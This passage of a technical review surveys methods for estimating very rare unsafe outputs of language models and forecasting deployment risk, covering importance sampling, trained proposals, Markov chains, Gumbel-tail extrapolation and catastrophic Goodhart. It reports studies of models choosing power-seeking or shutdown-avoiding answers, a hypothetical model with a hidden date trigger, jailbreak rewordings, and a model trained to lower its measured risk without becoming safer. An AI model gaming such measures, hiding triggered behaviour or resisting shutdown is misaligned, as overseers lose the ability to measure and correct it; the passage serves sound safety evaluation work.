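The figure of 5 in a trillion means that the steered Phi-4 did give harmful replies, but only ones that the original would almost never give. The original may have more natural harmful replies that the steered model never sampled, like the script in the database example. By Markov's inequality, the estimate supports a true probability of at least 2.5 in 10 trillion. It gives no upper limit, and even 10,000 ordinary replies without a harmful one would only bound the probability at 3 in 10,000. The plausible range would then cover nine orders of magnitude, so the figure is best read as showing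 only that the steered model produced no harmful reply that was likely under the original.

The judge's errors can also swamp such small numbers. One false alarm on a reply with a weight of about 1 would add 1 in 1,000 to an estimate based on 1,000 replies.

### Training the proposal

Yang and colleagues train the proposal instead of steering it, in a method they call Iterative Unalignment. The proposal starts as a copy of the model, and training adjusts a small set of added weights. Each of 300 training steps works as follows:

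1. Draw 128 outputs from the current proposal.
2. Adjust the proposal to increase a surrogate score minus λ times a penalty for departing from the original model.
3. Raise λ if the importance weights are too uneven, and lower it if they are more even than necessary.

The evaluator then freezes the proposal and draws fresh outputs for the estimate.

The surrogate provides a training signal before any failure has occurred. A yes-or-no judge can't do this, because almost every early output is a "no". If the event is that a certain token appears, the surrogate is that token's log-probability, averaged over positions. For an agent that has to gain extra permissions before it can delete data, Yang and colleagues suggest a surrogate that rewards the delete command alone. The agent will then also try to delete data without the permissions, but these attempts only waste samples, because they count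 as zero in the final estimate. A surrogate that covers only some of the ways to fail is much worse, because the proposal will rarely sample the others.

The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q/p) over outputs from the proposal. It depends mostly on outputs that the proposal produces often, so a small batch can measure it reasonably well. D, which appears in the variance formula, is harder to measure because its largest contributions come from failures that the proposal rarely produces, and a batch of 128 outputs usually misses them. The Kullback-Leibler penalty discourages the proposal from concentrating on a few failures, but it can't recover failures that the surrogate has missed.

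The method adjusts λ by the rule

new λ = λ × exp(0.01 × (target − effective share)),

with a minimum of 0.1. The effective share is the effective sample size divided by the number of outputs it is calculated from. Its target is 0.5% of the whole batch until a tenth of the outputs contain the event, and then 10% of those outputs. With a fixed λ, too small a value made the proposal collapse onto a few failures, and too large a value left many samples with no failures at all.

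### Testing it on events as rare as one in a billion

Any method can print a tiny probability, so Yang and colleagues chose events whose probabilities they could verify. Most of these events are that a chosen token appears at least once in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. Ordinary outputs are enough to estimate this probability precisely, without waiting for the token to appear:

P(token appears) = average of Σ P(token comes next, given the text so far),

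where the sum covers every position up to the token's first appearance. Every output contributes to the average, even if it doesn't contain the token. With about a million outputs, the relative standard error was around 1% for the rarest tokens. An evaluator can use this formula directly, without importance sampling, if a single recognisable token marks the unsafe action.

The 319 events were spread across GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Of these, 246 involved a single token, 10 required three tokens, and 63 required a profanity score above a threshold. The table shows what it took on GPT-2 to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value. The first row is an average over ten tokens in 50-token outputs, and the other rows are for 10-token outputs.

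| Event | Probability | Ordinary outputs | Outputs from the trained proposal | Saving in computing time, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token | 10^−8 to 10^−7 | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect", in order | 1.25 × 10^−6 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 3.7 × 10^−6 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| "the", "was", "and", in order | 2.6 × 10^−3 | 1,156 | 96 | none (59 times slower) |

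The number of ordinary outputs is close to 3/p in the last three rows, in line with the rule of three. Training a proposal for 10-token outputs on GPT-2 took as long as generating about 46,000 ordinary outputs. Direct sampling to this accuracy is therefore faster for a token with a probability above about 1 in 15,000.

The trained proposal needed fewer outputs than direct sampling in 230 of 235 single-token comparisons. When accuracy requirements were stricter, it also kept more of its advantage than two restricted versions, which could only add a fixed vector to the activations or to the token scores.

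Yang and colleagues also measured accuracy with only 128 outputs per estimate. For the 60 GPT-2 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15. These estimates are coarse, but 128 ordinary outputs without the token would only show that its probability is below about 2.3%.

There is much less evidence that the method works for realistic failures. In the single-token tests, the surrogate rewards almost exactly the event of interest, and such a close match will seldom be possible for something like deception. The error increased in preliminary tests with a worse match. Only the single-token events were as rare as 1 in a billion. The rarest three-token event had a probability of about 1 in a million, and the rarest profanity event about 6 in 100,000. Savings were much smaller for three-token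 events than for single-token events, especially when the tokens could appear in any order, because the proposal then has to cover more ways for the event to happen.

Gains were also generally smaller on Gemma-2 than on GPT-2, and both models are very small by current standards. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the lack of realistic failures with verifiable probabilities. Without them, nobody can tell how accurate the method would be on the cases that matter most.

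### A Markov chain guided by a score

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) sample unusual outputs without training a proposal distribution. They multiply each output's probability by e^(λ × score), where the score measures how extreme the output is and λ sets how strongly to favour extreme outputs. They can't sample directly from the resulting distribution, so they use a Markov chain, in which each text is a modified version of the last.

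The chain cuts the current text at a random point and has the model write a new ending. If the score rises, the chain accepts the new text. Otherwise, it accepts the new text with probability e^(λ × (new score − old score)) and keeps the old text the rest of the time. A final calculation combines the chains for different values of λ and removes the weighting, which gives the distribution of scores under the original model.

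Dorman and colleagues tested this on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, estimating how often it produces text that is hard to read. With about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million direct samples, the chains reached parts of the tail orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling could. Many of the least readable texts repeated one syllable over and over, and the model assigned them surprisingly high probability.

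The distributions of readability and text probability were both strongly non-Gaussian. Dorman and colleagues attribute this to correlations between tokens, which they say make rare outcomes more likely. They had no independent check on their estimates in the far tail. When they doubled the length of the chains, some of those estimates changed by nearly 100%, so these are probably reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

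Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on five single-token events, allowing the Markov chain 1.38 times as much computation:

| True probability | Trained proposal | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10^−4 | 6.2 × 10^−4 | 6.0 × 10^−4 |
| 1.1 × 10^−5 | 7.5 × 10^−6 | 7.4 × 10^−6 |
| 1.8 × 10^−6 | 2.4 × 10^−6 | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10^−7 | 9.4 × 10^−8 | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10^−8 | 1.3 × 10^−8 | 0 |

The Markov chain never produced the three rarest tokens. But Yang and colleagues used the same range of λ for every event without tuning it, and the range seems to have been too low. The most common token appeared in about 1 in 1,000 of the Markov-chain samples, only 1.7 times its ordinary rate, but in 62% of the trained proposal's outputs. A larger λ might have produced the rarer tokens, so the comparison is better evidence about this range of λ than about the method. Yang and colleagues also warn that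 chains can pass the standard convergence test without reaching the event.

### Random inputs and a Gaussian fit

In 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published work by Wu and Hilton on a different source of randomness. The inputs were random, and the models always chose the most likely next token. Wu and Hilton studied the probability that a random input makes the model output a particular token.

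The experiments used models with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions. For each distribution, the targets were 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method was limited to about 65,000 model runs, so direct sampling would usually miss the target.

Two of the methods used importance sampling over inputs. The first changed the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token raised the target token's score. The second used a Markov chain, which could also find combinations of input tokens that had an effect. The first method worked better on smaller models, and the second on larger ones.

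The alternative was activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to values inside the model and calculates the probability from its tail. In the simplest version, Wu and Hilton fitted a Gaussian to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any token, then calculated the probability that the gap reaches zero. This was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. A more complex version divided the final activations into two parts, treated them as independent, and recombined them to turn n samples into n² artificial ones. It performed better than the Gaussian version but worse than importance sampling.

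The Gaussian model clearly failed here, but the result doesn't show that it understated the risk. The gap can never be above zero, because no token can score higher than the highest-scoring one, so a Gaussian has the wrong shape near zero, the region that matters most. ARC also rescaled each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them, which would have corrected much of any consistent overestimate or underestimate. The Gaussian probably did badly because its estimates didn't reliably separate more probable tokens from less probable ones.

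ARC still considers extrapolation worth pursuing, because importance sampling has to find examples of the failure, and this is sometimes computationally infeasible. For example, no feasible search can find an input that gives a chosen output from a cryptographic hash function, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. According to Yang and colleagues, Cao and colleagues (2026) have since made importance sampling over random inputs more efficient.

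### Reaching the event in stages

Adaptive multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues applied to image classifiers in 2019, reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. The evaluator draws 1,000 samples and sets a threshold at the score that the top tenth exceed. They copy those 100 samples and vary the copies at random, rejecting any change that lowers a score below the threshold. The top tenth of the new samples set the next threshold. Each round reaches an event ten times rarer, so nine rounds reach 1 in a billion. If the samples in each round were independent, the relative error would be about 28%.

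This requires a score that rises as the agent approaches failure. If an agent behaves normally until a trigger appears and then fails at once, raising the level gradually will not bring the samples closer to the trigger.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Access to the model | Signal to guide the search | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | outputs | none | none |
| Adding up next-token probabilities | token probabilities | none, but one token must mark the failure | none |
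| Steered proposal | activations and token probabilities | a judge | prompts or replies to set the direction, and harmful replies for tuning |
| Iterative Unalignment | trainable weights | a surrogate that training can follow | none |
| Score-guided Markov chain | outputs, including new endings for partial texts | a graded score | none |
| Importance sampling over inputs | weights | the target token's score | none |
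| Multilevel splitting | outputs for modified samples | a graded score | none |

An outside evaluator who can only request outputs is limited to direct sampling and, if the interface can continue partial text, the score-guided Markov chain or splitting. For an evaluator with access to the weights, the choice depends mainly on what they know about the failure. Steering suits behaviour that is easy to provoke with prompts, such as answering harmful requests. Iterative Unalignment is better for a failure that nobody has seen yet but that requires a recognisable step, such as a delete command.

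Evaluators should first try any method on a more common version of the failure, for which direct sampling can provide a reference value. If the method's result disagrees with that value, its estimate for the rare version deserves little trust. Agreement is less conclusive, because the rare version may happen in ways that the common one does not.

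## Forecasting deployment risk from a small set of inputs

Even an exact elicitation probability describes only one input, and users of a deployed model will send many inputs that no evaluator has tried. Small changes in wording can change the probability greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, and estimated how often each version produced a harmful reply. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimate was about 1 in 8 million, but it was 28% for the rewording most likely to produce a harmful reply.

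The highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high, but direct sampling supports the pattern. With 100 ordinary replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of a set of 100 requests and to 61% of the worst rewordings of those requests.

When elicitation probabilities differ this much between inputs, most of the risk can come from a few of them. Suppose ten out of 100,000 inputs have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, and the rest have a probability of 1 in 100 million. The ten inputs account for 91% of the expected unsafe outputs, but a random evaluation set of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing none of them.

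### Three measures of deployment risk

Anthropic forecasts three quantities for a deployment with n inputs:

- The **worst-input probability** is the largest elicitation probability among the n inputs.
- The **behaviour frequency** is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- The **aggregate risk** is the probability of at least one unsafe output when the model answers each input once. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁, …, pₙ, it equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

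The worst-input probability and the aggregate risk can give very different impressions of the same model. The worst-input probability matters most if an attacker can find the best jailbreak and reuse it, while the aggregate risk also counts the many inputs that are each unlikely to succeed.

For n inputs drawn independently from one distribution, the expected aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p̄)^n, where p̄ is the mean elicitation probability. An evaluator can estimate p̄ by drawing one reply per input and counting failures, so a forecast is useful mainly when p̄ is too small to estimate this way.

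The worst-input probability varies between deployments, even for the same model. Anthropic therefore forecasts a fixed value close to it, Q(n), the elicitation probability exceeded by one input in n.

### From ten scores to a forecast

The forecast starts from an evaluation set of m inputs with measured elicitation probabilities and has five steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
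2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share S of all inputs that would exceed each one. For the i-th highest score, this is i/(m + 1).
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points by least squares.
4. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Convert the score back to a probability, p = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

(Anthropic's printed formula for the fourth step has the wrong sign in front of b.)

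The score is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, −1.93 for 1 in 1,000, 0.37 for 50% and 4.60 for 99%. It has no upper or lower limit, so extending the line cannot produce a probability above 1.

A straight line for ln S means that the scores have an exponential tail. Anthropic justifies this with extreme-value theory, assuming that the maximum score follows a Gumbel distribution in the limit, and calls the procedure the Gumbel-tail method. It supports the assumption by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. The loss here is −ln p for the desired text, and trying more inputs resembles optimising for longer. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but is not a derivation.

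### A forecast from 1,000 to 100,000 inputs

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 inputs and fits a line to the ten highest scores. On this line, one input in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 1,000. The scores at these two points are −2.22 and −1.93, so the line is

ln S = −8.0ψ − 22.4.

For 100,000 inputs, ln S is −11.5, the score is −1.36 and the elicitation probability is e^(−3.89), or about 2.1%. Each tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies −ln p by the same factor, here 3/4, which gives a shortcut for the calculation.

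| Number of inputs | Score that one of them exceeds | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 10^−4, or 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 10^−3, or 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.65 | 10^−2.25, or 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 10^−1.69, or 2.1% |

The same line gives the behaviour frequency. An elicitation probability of 10% corresponds to a score of −0.83, and about one input in 6.6 million scores higher than that.

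Anthropic calculates the aggregate risk by simulating deployments, using the measured elicitation probabilities for ordinary inputs and the line for rarer ones. In this example, a deployment of 100,000 inputs would have about a 42% chance of at least one unsafe output from the top 1% of inputs alone. The aggregate risk can therefore be high even if no single input is likely to produce an unsafe output.

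### The comparison with a Gaussian

Anthropic compared this method with a Gaussian fitted to the same scores, which makes its experiments probably the clearest test of a Gaussian tail for language models. The baseline uses the mean and standard deviation of all the scores in the evaluation set. It forecasts the worst-input probability as the expected maximum of n draws from that Gaussian, converted back to a probability. (Anthropic calls it the log-normal method, because a Gaussian score makes −ln p lognormal.)

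In the misuse experiments, a model trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The elicitation probability usually measured how likely the tested model was to output one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated in a single pass through that model. Anthropic used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-input probability in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, for two Claude models and their base models.

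In the experiments on misaligned actions, the inputs were about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions in which one answer was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose that answer.

The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten in either direction.

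| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-input probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 0.84 to 0.76 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-input probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-input probability over ten questions | 0.10 | 0.14 |

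(The ranges are for evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 inputs. The aggregate-risk forecasts used 1,000.)

The Gaussian did worse in every row. It underestimated the worst-input probability, which is the more dangerous error, in 72% of the misuse forecasts, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. Anthropic treats a rate of 50% as unbiased. However, the highest of n independent draws exceeds Q(n) about 63% of the time, so even a forecast of exactly Q(n) would usually be too low. A rate of 34% therefore suggests that the Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate the risk.

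Its errors were also large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, although 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. With 100 evaluation inputs and a deployment of 10,000, the Gaussian was very slightly better, with an error of 2.10 compared with 2.15. With 1,000 evaluation inputs, the Gaussian's error was 2.03 and the other method's was 1.29.

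Averaging the behaviour-frequency forecasts from many evaluation sets reduced the Gumbel-tail method's error for misuse from 0.80 to 0.38, but reduced the Gaussian method's error only from 3.66 to 3.45. Most of the Gumbel-tail error was therefore noise from the choice of evaluation set, while most of the Gaussian error was systematic.

The two methods' results were closest in the last row of the table, for which Anthropic drew random groups of ten questions and took the mean, geometric mean or minimum of the ten probabilities of a misaligned answer. Measured in percentage points, the Gaussian was slightly more accurate, with an average error of 6 compared with 7 for the Gumbel-tail method. The methods tended to err in opposite directions, with the Gaussian too low in 80% of forecasts and the Gumbel-tail method too low in 22%.

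### Tail shape and choice of data

The comparison changes two things at once. The Gumbel-tail method assumes an exponential tail and uses the ten highest scores, while the baseline assumes a Gaussian tail and uses all the scores. A Gaussian that passes through the same two points as the line in the worked example separates these effects:

| Quantity | Exponential tail | Gaussian through the same two points |
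|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability that one input in 100,000 exceeds | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Share of inputs with an elicitation probability above 10% | 1 in 6.6 million | 1 in 1.1 billion |

The shape of the tail changes the forecast of the worst-input probability by less than a factor of two, so much of the baseline's error there may have come from fitting the ordinary scores instead of the highest ones. The same small difference in shape changes the forecast of the behaviour frequency by a factor of about 160, which helps explain why the Gaussian did so badly on it. A fairer test would fit both tails to the same high scores.

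Extreme-value theory also does not favour the straight line over the Gaussian, since both have a Gumbel limit. That limit justifies a straight line over a short distance but not over an arbitrary one, as the earlier example of an exponential tail attached to a Gaussian showed.

### How much ten scores can determine

The Gumbel-tail method fixes the tail type in advance, which is equivalent to setting the shape parameter ξ of a generalised Pareto distribution to zero. The next table shows how much this choice matters in the worked example by changing only ξ and keeping the threshold and scale of the fitted tail.

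| Shape ξ | One input in 1,000 exceeds | One input in 100,000 exceeds | One input in a billion exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.07% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 0.10% | 2.1% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 0.17% | 24% | almost 100% |

Ten exceedances can't distinguish these cases, because the standard error of ξ would be about 0.3. Fixing ξ leaves this uncertainty out of the calculation, but the forecast is still subject to it. Even with ξ fixed at zero, ten scores determine the slope of the line only to within roughly 45%. If the level for 1,000 inputs stays the same, changing the slope by that much moves the forecast for 100,000 inputs to about 1% or 9%. Anthropic acknowledges that its forecasts are sensitive to the particular evaluation set, and suggests testing how well each extreme-value distribution fits and adding uncertainty estimates.

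The method also has a bias that doesn't depend on the model. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, showed that with ten scores it overshoots on average even when the tail is exactly exponential. On average, a new score has a 1 in 1,001 chance of exceeding the highest of 1,000 scores. But the line uses the logarithm of that chance, and on that scale the highest scores are typically rarer than the method assumes. The fitted scores therefore rise too quickly with the number of inputs. This may partly explain why the Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low only 34% of the time.

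Noise in the measured probabilities adds to the overestimate. Suppose all 1,000 inputs have an elicitation probability of 0.5%, and the evaluator draws 100 replies to each. About 14 inputs will produce three or more unsafe replies by chance. The ten highest measured probabilities will then be at least 3%, and the line will extrapolate from differences that are only noise. Drawing fresh replies to the highest-scoring inputs would reveal the problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests basing the forecast on its more precise estimates of single elicitation probabilities, and Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates the same way.

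Anthropic tested the method with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku. It drew 100 to 500 replies per prompt and counted those that contained a keyword from the harmful instructions. Forecasts of the worst-input probability were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest probability in deployment would equal the highest in the evaluation set. When the true probability rose above 50% only in deployment, the method predicted this 75% of the time. Anthropic could not fit the Gaussian baseline because too many prompts had no harmful replies.

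These experiments differ substantially from a real deployment. Language models wrote all the inputs, and the models tested are now several generations old. The largest extrapolation was less than three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 inputs to a billion would require six. The evaluation and deployment inputs also came from the same generator, so the results don't show what happens when users change their behaviour.

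### Kinds of input missing from the evaluation set

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They measured the probability that the model's reply began with an offensive word. Although the method tends to overestimate, its forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. It can therefore understate the risk on real inputs.

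The model-dependent part of the error can be divided into two terms. One comes from the shape of the scores' tail. The fitted line is too low if the tail is heavier than exponential and too high if it is lighter. The other term comes from rare kinds of input that the evaluation set happens to miss.

As with the rare sensor fault in the earlier GPD example, an evaluator cannot tell from the ordinary scores that a rare type of input is missing. If one input in 20,000 contains a trick that succeeds half the time, a sample of 1,000 evaluation inputs will probably include none of them, but a deployment of 100,000 will include about five. The evaluator in the worked example would then forecast a worst-input probability of 2.1%, when the true value is 50%.

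The size of the evaluation set can even reverse the direction of the error. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-0.6B, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the same kind of offensive opening for deployments ten times the size of the evaluation set. On average, the forecasts were too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts and too high with 25,000. The researchers suggest that the scores approach an upper limit while the line continues past it, but they couldn't confirm this with their checks. An evaluator therefore can't correct the forecast with a fixed safety margin calibrated at one scale.

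They propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a larger simulated deployment, and trained the model to reduce the forecast error. Their main test was a game in which a small model had to keep a password secret and the most effective attacks were usually missing from the evaluation set. Training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks much less likely.

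A model trained this way can learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer. The risk score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in larger models by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained one in none. The training requires a large set of inputs similar to those in deployment, so it doesn't help with a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

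### Forecasts that stop at the largest observation

Angell and colleagues also forecast the risk on unseen inputs, but without extrapolating a tail. Let F(τ) be the share of evaluation inputs with an elicitation probability of at most τ. If n new inputs come independently from the same distribution, the chance that at least one exceeds τ is approximately

1 − F(τ)^n.

Angell and colleagues present this method as an application of extreme-value theory, but say in an appendix that they don't rely on the theory's limiting distributions. The formula raises the observed distribution F to the power n. If τ is above the highest elicitation probability in the evaluation set, F(τ) is 1, so the forecast is zero however large the deployment is.

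Their test used 7,725 rewordings of the 309 requests, with a random 30% for evaluation and the other 70% as the deployment, so the deployment was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. If none of the roughly 2,300 evaluation inputs exceeds a threshold, the formula gives zero probability that any of the 5,400 deployment inputs will. But by the rule of three, up to about 1 input in 770 could exceed it, and at that rate at least one deployment input almost certainly would.

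The random split also makes the test easier. With 25 rewordings per request, the chance that a given request has none in the evaluation set is 0.7^25, or about 1 in 7,500, so nearly every request must have had rewordings on both sides of the split. The close match that Angell and colleagues report is good evidence that the method predicts the risk of new wordings of familiar requests, which is useful because wording matters so much. Testing it on new requests would require keeping all the rewordings of each request on the same side.

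### Repeated attempts at the same inputs

A deployment can also grow because users try the same requests again. For one input with elicitation probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail falls exponentially with k. But when this chance is averaged over many inputs, it often falls much more slowly, as a power of k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) traced this slower decline to inputs with very small success probabilities.

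If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1), with constant C, the share of inputs that have resisted all k attempts is approximately

∫ C p^(b − 1) e^(−kp) dp = C Γ(b) k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The easy inputs soon succeed, and those that remain are increasingly the hard ones. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, under mild conditions, so a power law in k implies a power-law density near zero.

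Ignoring this variation overstates the risk. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, 1/(k + 1) of the inputs resist k attempts, which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. An evaluator who assumed every input had the average probability of 50% would expect only 0.2% to resist after 9 attempts and practically none after 99.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on jailbreaks of several commercial models, using 159 harmful prompts. The success rate on each prompt followed the exponential formula, and the average followed a power law except for Llama 3 8B, whose failures fell faster than any power law. Attackers broke that model on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very resistant prompts to slow the average decline in failures.

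They also used the distribution of p to forecast the power law. Their method fits a curve to the measured success rates and treats a prompt with no successes as having a small unknown probability rather than zero. On simulated data, its relative error in the exponent b was about a tenth of that from fitting a line to the average success rates. This forecast depends on the prompts least likely to succeed, while Anthropic's depends on those most likely to, so a good fit at one end of the distribution is little evidence of a good fit at the other.

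### Simulated deployments

Developers can also estimate risk directly on inputs that resemble real use. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's deployment simulation does this for undesired behaviours but loses resolution when they become rare enough. A tail forecast would be most useful for behaviours that rare.

Eshra and colleagues avoid extrapolation by moving towards rarer prompts in stages, much as multilevel splitting does. They turn random Gaussian vectors into strings of tokens, prompt the model with these, and concentrate on the strings that produce the longest or most repetitive replies. The method requires only the model's replies, so they could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessively long output, and they report that as few as 200 evaluations can be enough. However, the resulting probabilities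 apply to the artificial prompts and depend on which model supplies the tokens. Eshra and colleagues recommend using them to compare models under the same conditions, not to estimate how often a behaviour will occur in deployment.

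## When the measured probability no longer applies

Each estimate so far applies to one policy, one distribution of inputs and one judge. A correct estimate can become wrong if users send different inputs, if the developer trains the model further, or if agents that the evaluator tested separately begin to influence one another. If the judge makes mistakes, the estimate reflected those mistakes as well as unsafe actions from the start.

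### Changed inputs

As the rewordings by Angell and colleagues showed, the inputs don't have to change much. Two more rows from their table, each for a different request, give the estimated probability of a harmful reply:

| Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 rewordings | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10^−7 | 0.19 | 200,000-fold |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10^−7 | 1.4 × 10^−3 | 10,000-fold |

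If 10,000 users send Phi-4 the original wording, the expected number of harmful replies is about 0.01. If 1% of them use the riskiest rewording instead, the expected number is about 19.

The overall probability of an unsafe action is an average over kinds of input, weighted by how common each kind is. If no kind of input is more than R times as common in deployment as in the test, the overall probability can rise by at most a factor of R. This limit is useful when the frequencies of tested inputs change, but not when deployment includes a kind of input that the test left out, because R is then infinite. Anthropic avoids this problem in its forecasts by assuming that the inputs stay the same.

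To check for a shift, the evaluator can leave whole kinds of request out of the evaluation set and see how well the estimate predicts the rate of unsafe actions on them. After release, they can repeat the measurement on a fresh sample of real inputs and track how many are unlike anything in the original set.

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the Alignment Research Center's work, Hilton (2025) gives such shifts as the main reason to care about tiny probabilities. He imagines a model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. The share of inputs that trigger the failure then rises from almost none to almost all.

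An evaluator searching for this failure would have to write documents that convince the model it is 2032, which is hard without knowing, for example, who will be president. Hilton suggests randomising the details the evaluator can't guess, so that a tiny share of the documents is convincing. No sample of ordinary size would contain one of them, but a method that could estimate the probability of failure over the whole distribution might still reveal the trigger.

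A listener asked why the probability on ordinary inputs should be informative about more adversarial ones. Hilton replied that the evaluator still has to think of plausible situations, as in any adversarial testing. This is a substantial concession, because the evaluator must still guess the general form of the trigger, though not its details.

### Estimates from inside the model

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for calculating such probabilities from a model's internal structure, without finding an input that causes the failure. Suppose a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is too small to measure by sampling. But if a single cause activates all 20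 features on one in a million inputs, assuming independence makes the estimate too low by 34 orders of magnitude.

The simplest version of the method fits a Gaussian to the values in the network's first layer, then calculates the Gaussian that best matches each following layer in turn, up to the output. The Alignment Research Center considers this layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed.

The method does not keep a record of how the network computed each value. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes the same function and compares the answers. The two answers always agree, but the method treats them as independent coin tosses, so it estimates a 50% chance of agreement.

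The estimate also depends on which internal states the fitted distribution allows. If the distribution includes combinations of values that no input can produce, a network that checks its internal values for consistency can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong. If it excludes them, it corresponds to some set of real inputs, and the estimate will usually be zero when failing inputs are too hard to find, which is the situation the method was meant for.

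The Center also acknowledges that accurate estimates are computationally infeasible in general, and that a model might have information about a future input that no evaluator could construct. It hopes only for estimates good enough to detect a model acting catastrophically on purpose. Like the methods that Wu and Hilton tested, its methods had not beaten importance sampling. By October 2025, according to Hilton, the team had moved to simpler networks, mostly with random weights. There are strong reasons to want such estimates, but evaluators can't yet rely on them for a deployed model.

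### Selection and further training

The policy can change as well as the inputs. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n replies and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. It can return an unsafe reply only if at least one of the n is unsafe, so the evaluator can multiply the original estimate by n to get an upper limit on the new probability. With n = 1,000, a one-in-a-million probability of an unsafe reply can rise to about one in a thousand, and it will if the reward model scores unsafe replies above safe ones.

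Further training has no such limit. Developers often train a model to raise its reward minus a penalty for Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, the same penalty that Yang and colleagues used for their proposals. If training raises the probability of an unsafe action from p to q, the divergence must be at least

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Raising an action's probability from one in a million to 1% requires a divergence of only 0.08, and raising it from one in a billion to 1% requires 0.15. Making the action a thousand times rarer before training therefore less than doubles the divergence needed for it to reach 1%.

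Training can change the probability of unsafe behaviour, so the evaluator should repeat the estimate after every round. A partial check that takes little compute is to keep the unsafe outputs already found for an input and calculate their probabilities under the new model. The sum of these probabilities, counting each distinct output once, is a lower bound on the new probability of unsafe behaviour on that input.

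### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa and colleagues showed that a KL penalty can fail to protect against errors in the reward. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of an output and X is the error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is light-tailed, a policy can have arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence from the original model and almost no gain in utility. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

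The proof constructs such a policy. Let the original average reward be 0, and choose a high level t. The new policy produces rewards above t with probability c/t, and otherwise keeps the relative probabilities of outputs unchanged. Each of these rewards is at least t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. For large t, the divergence is at most about

(c/t) × ln(1/P(U > t)),

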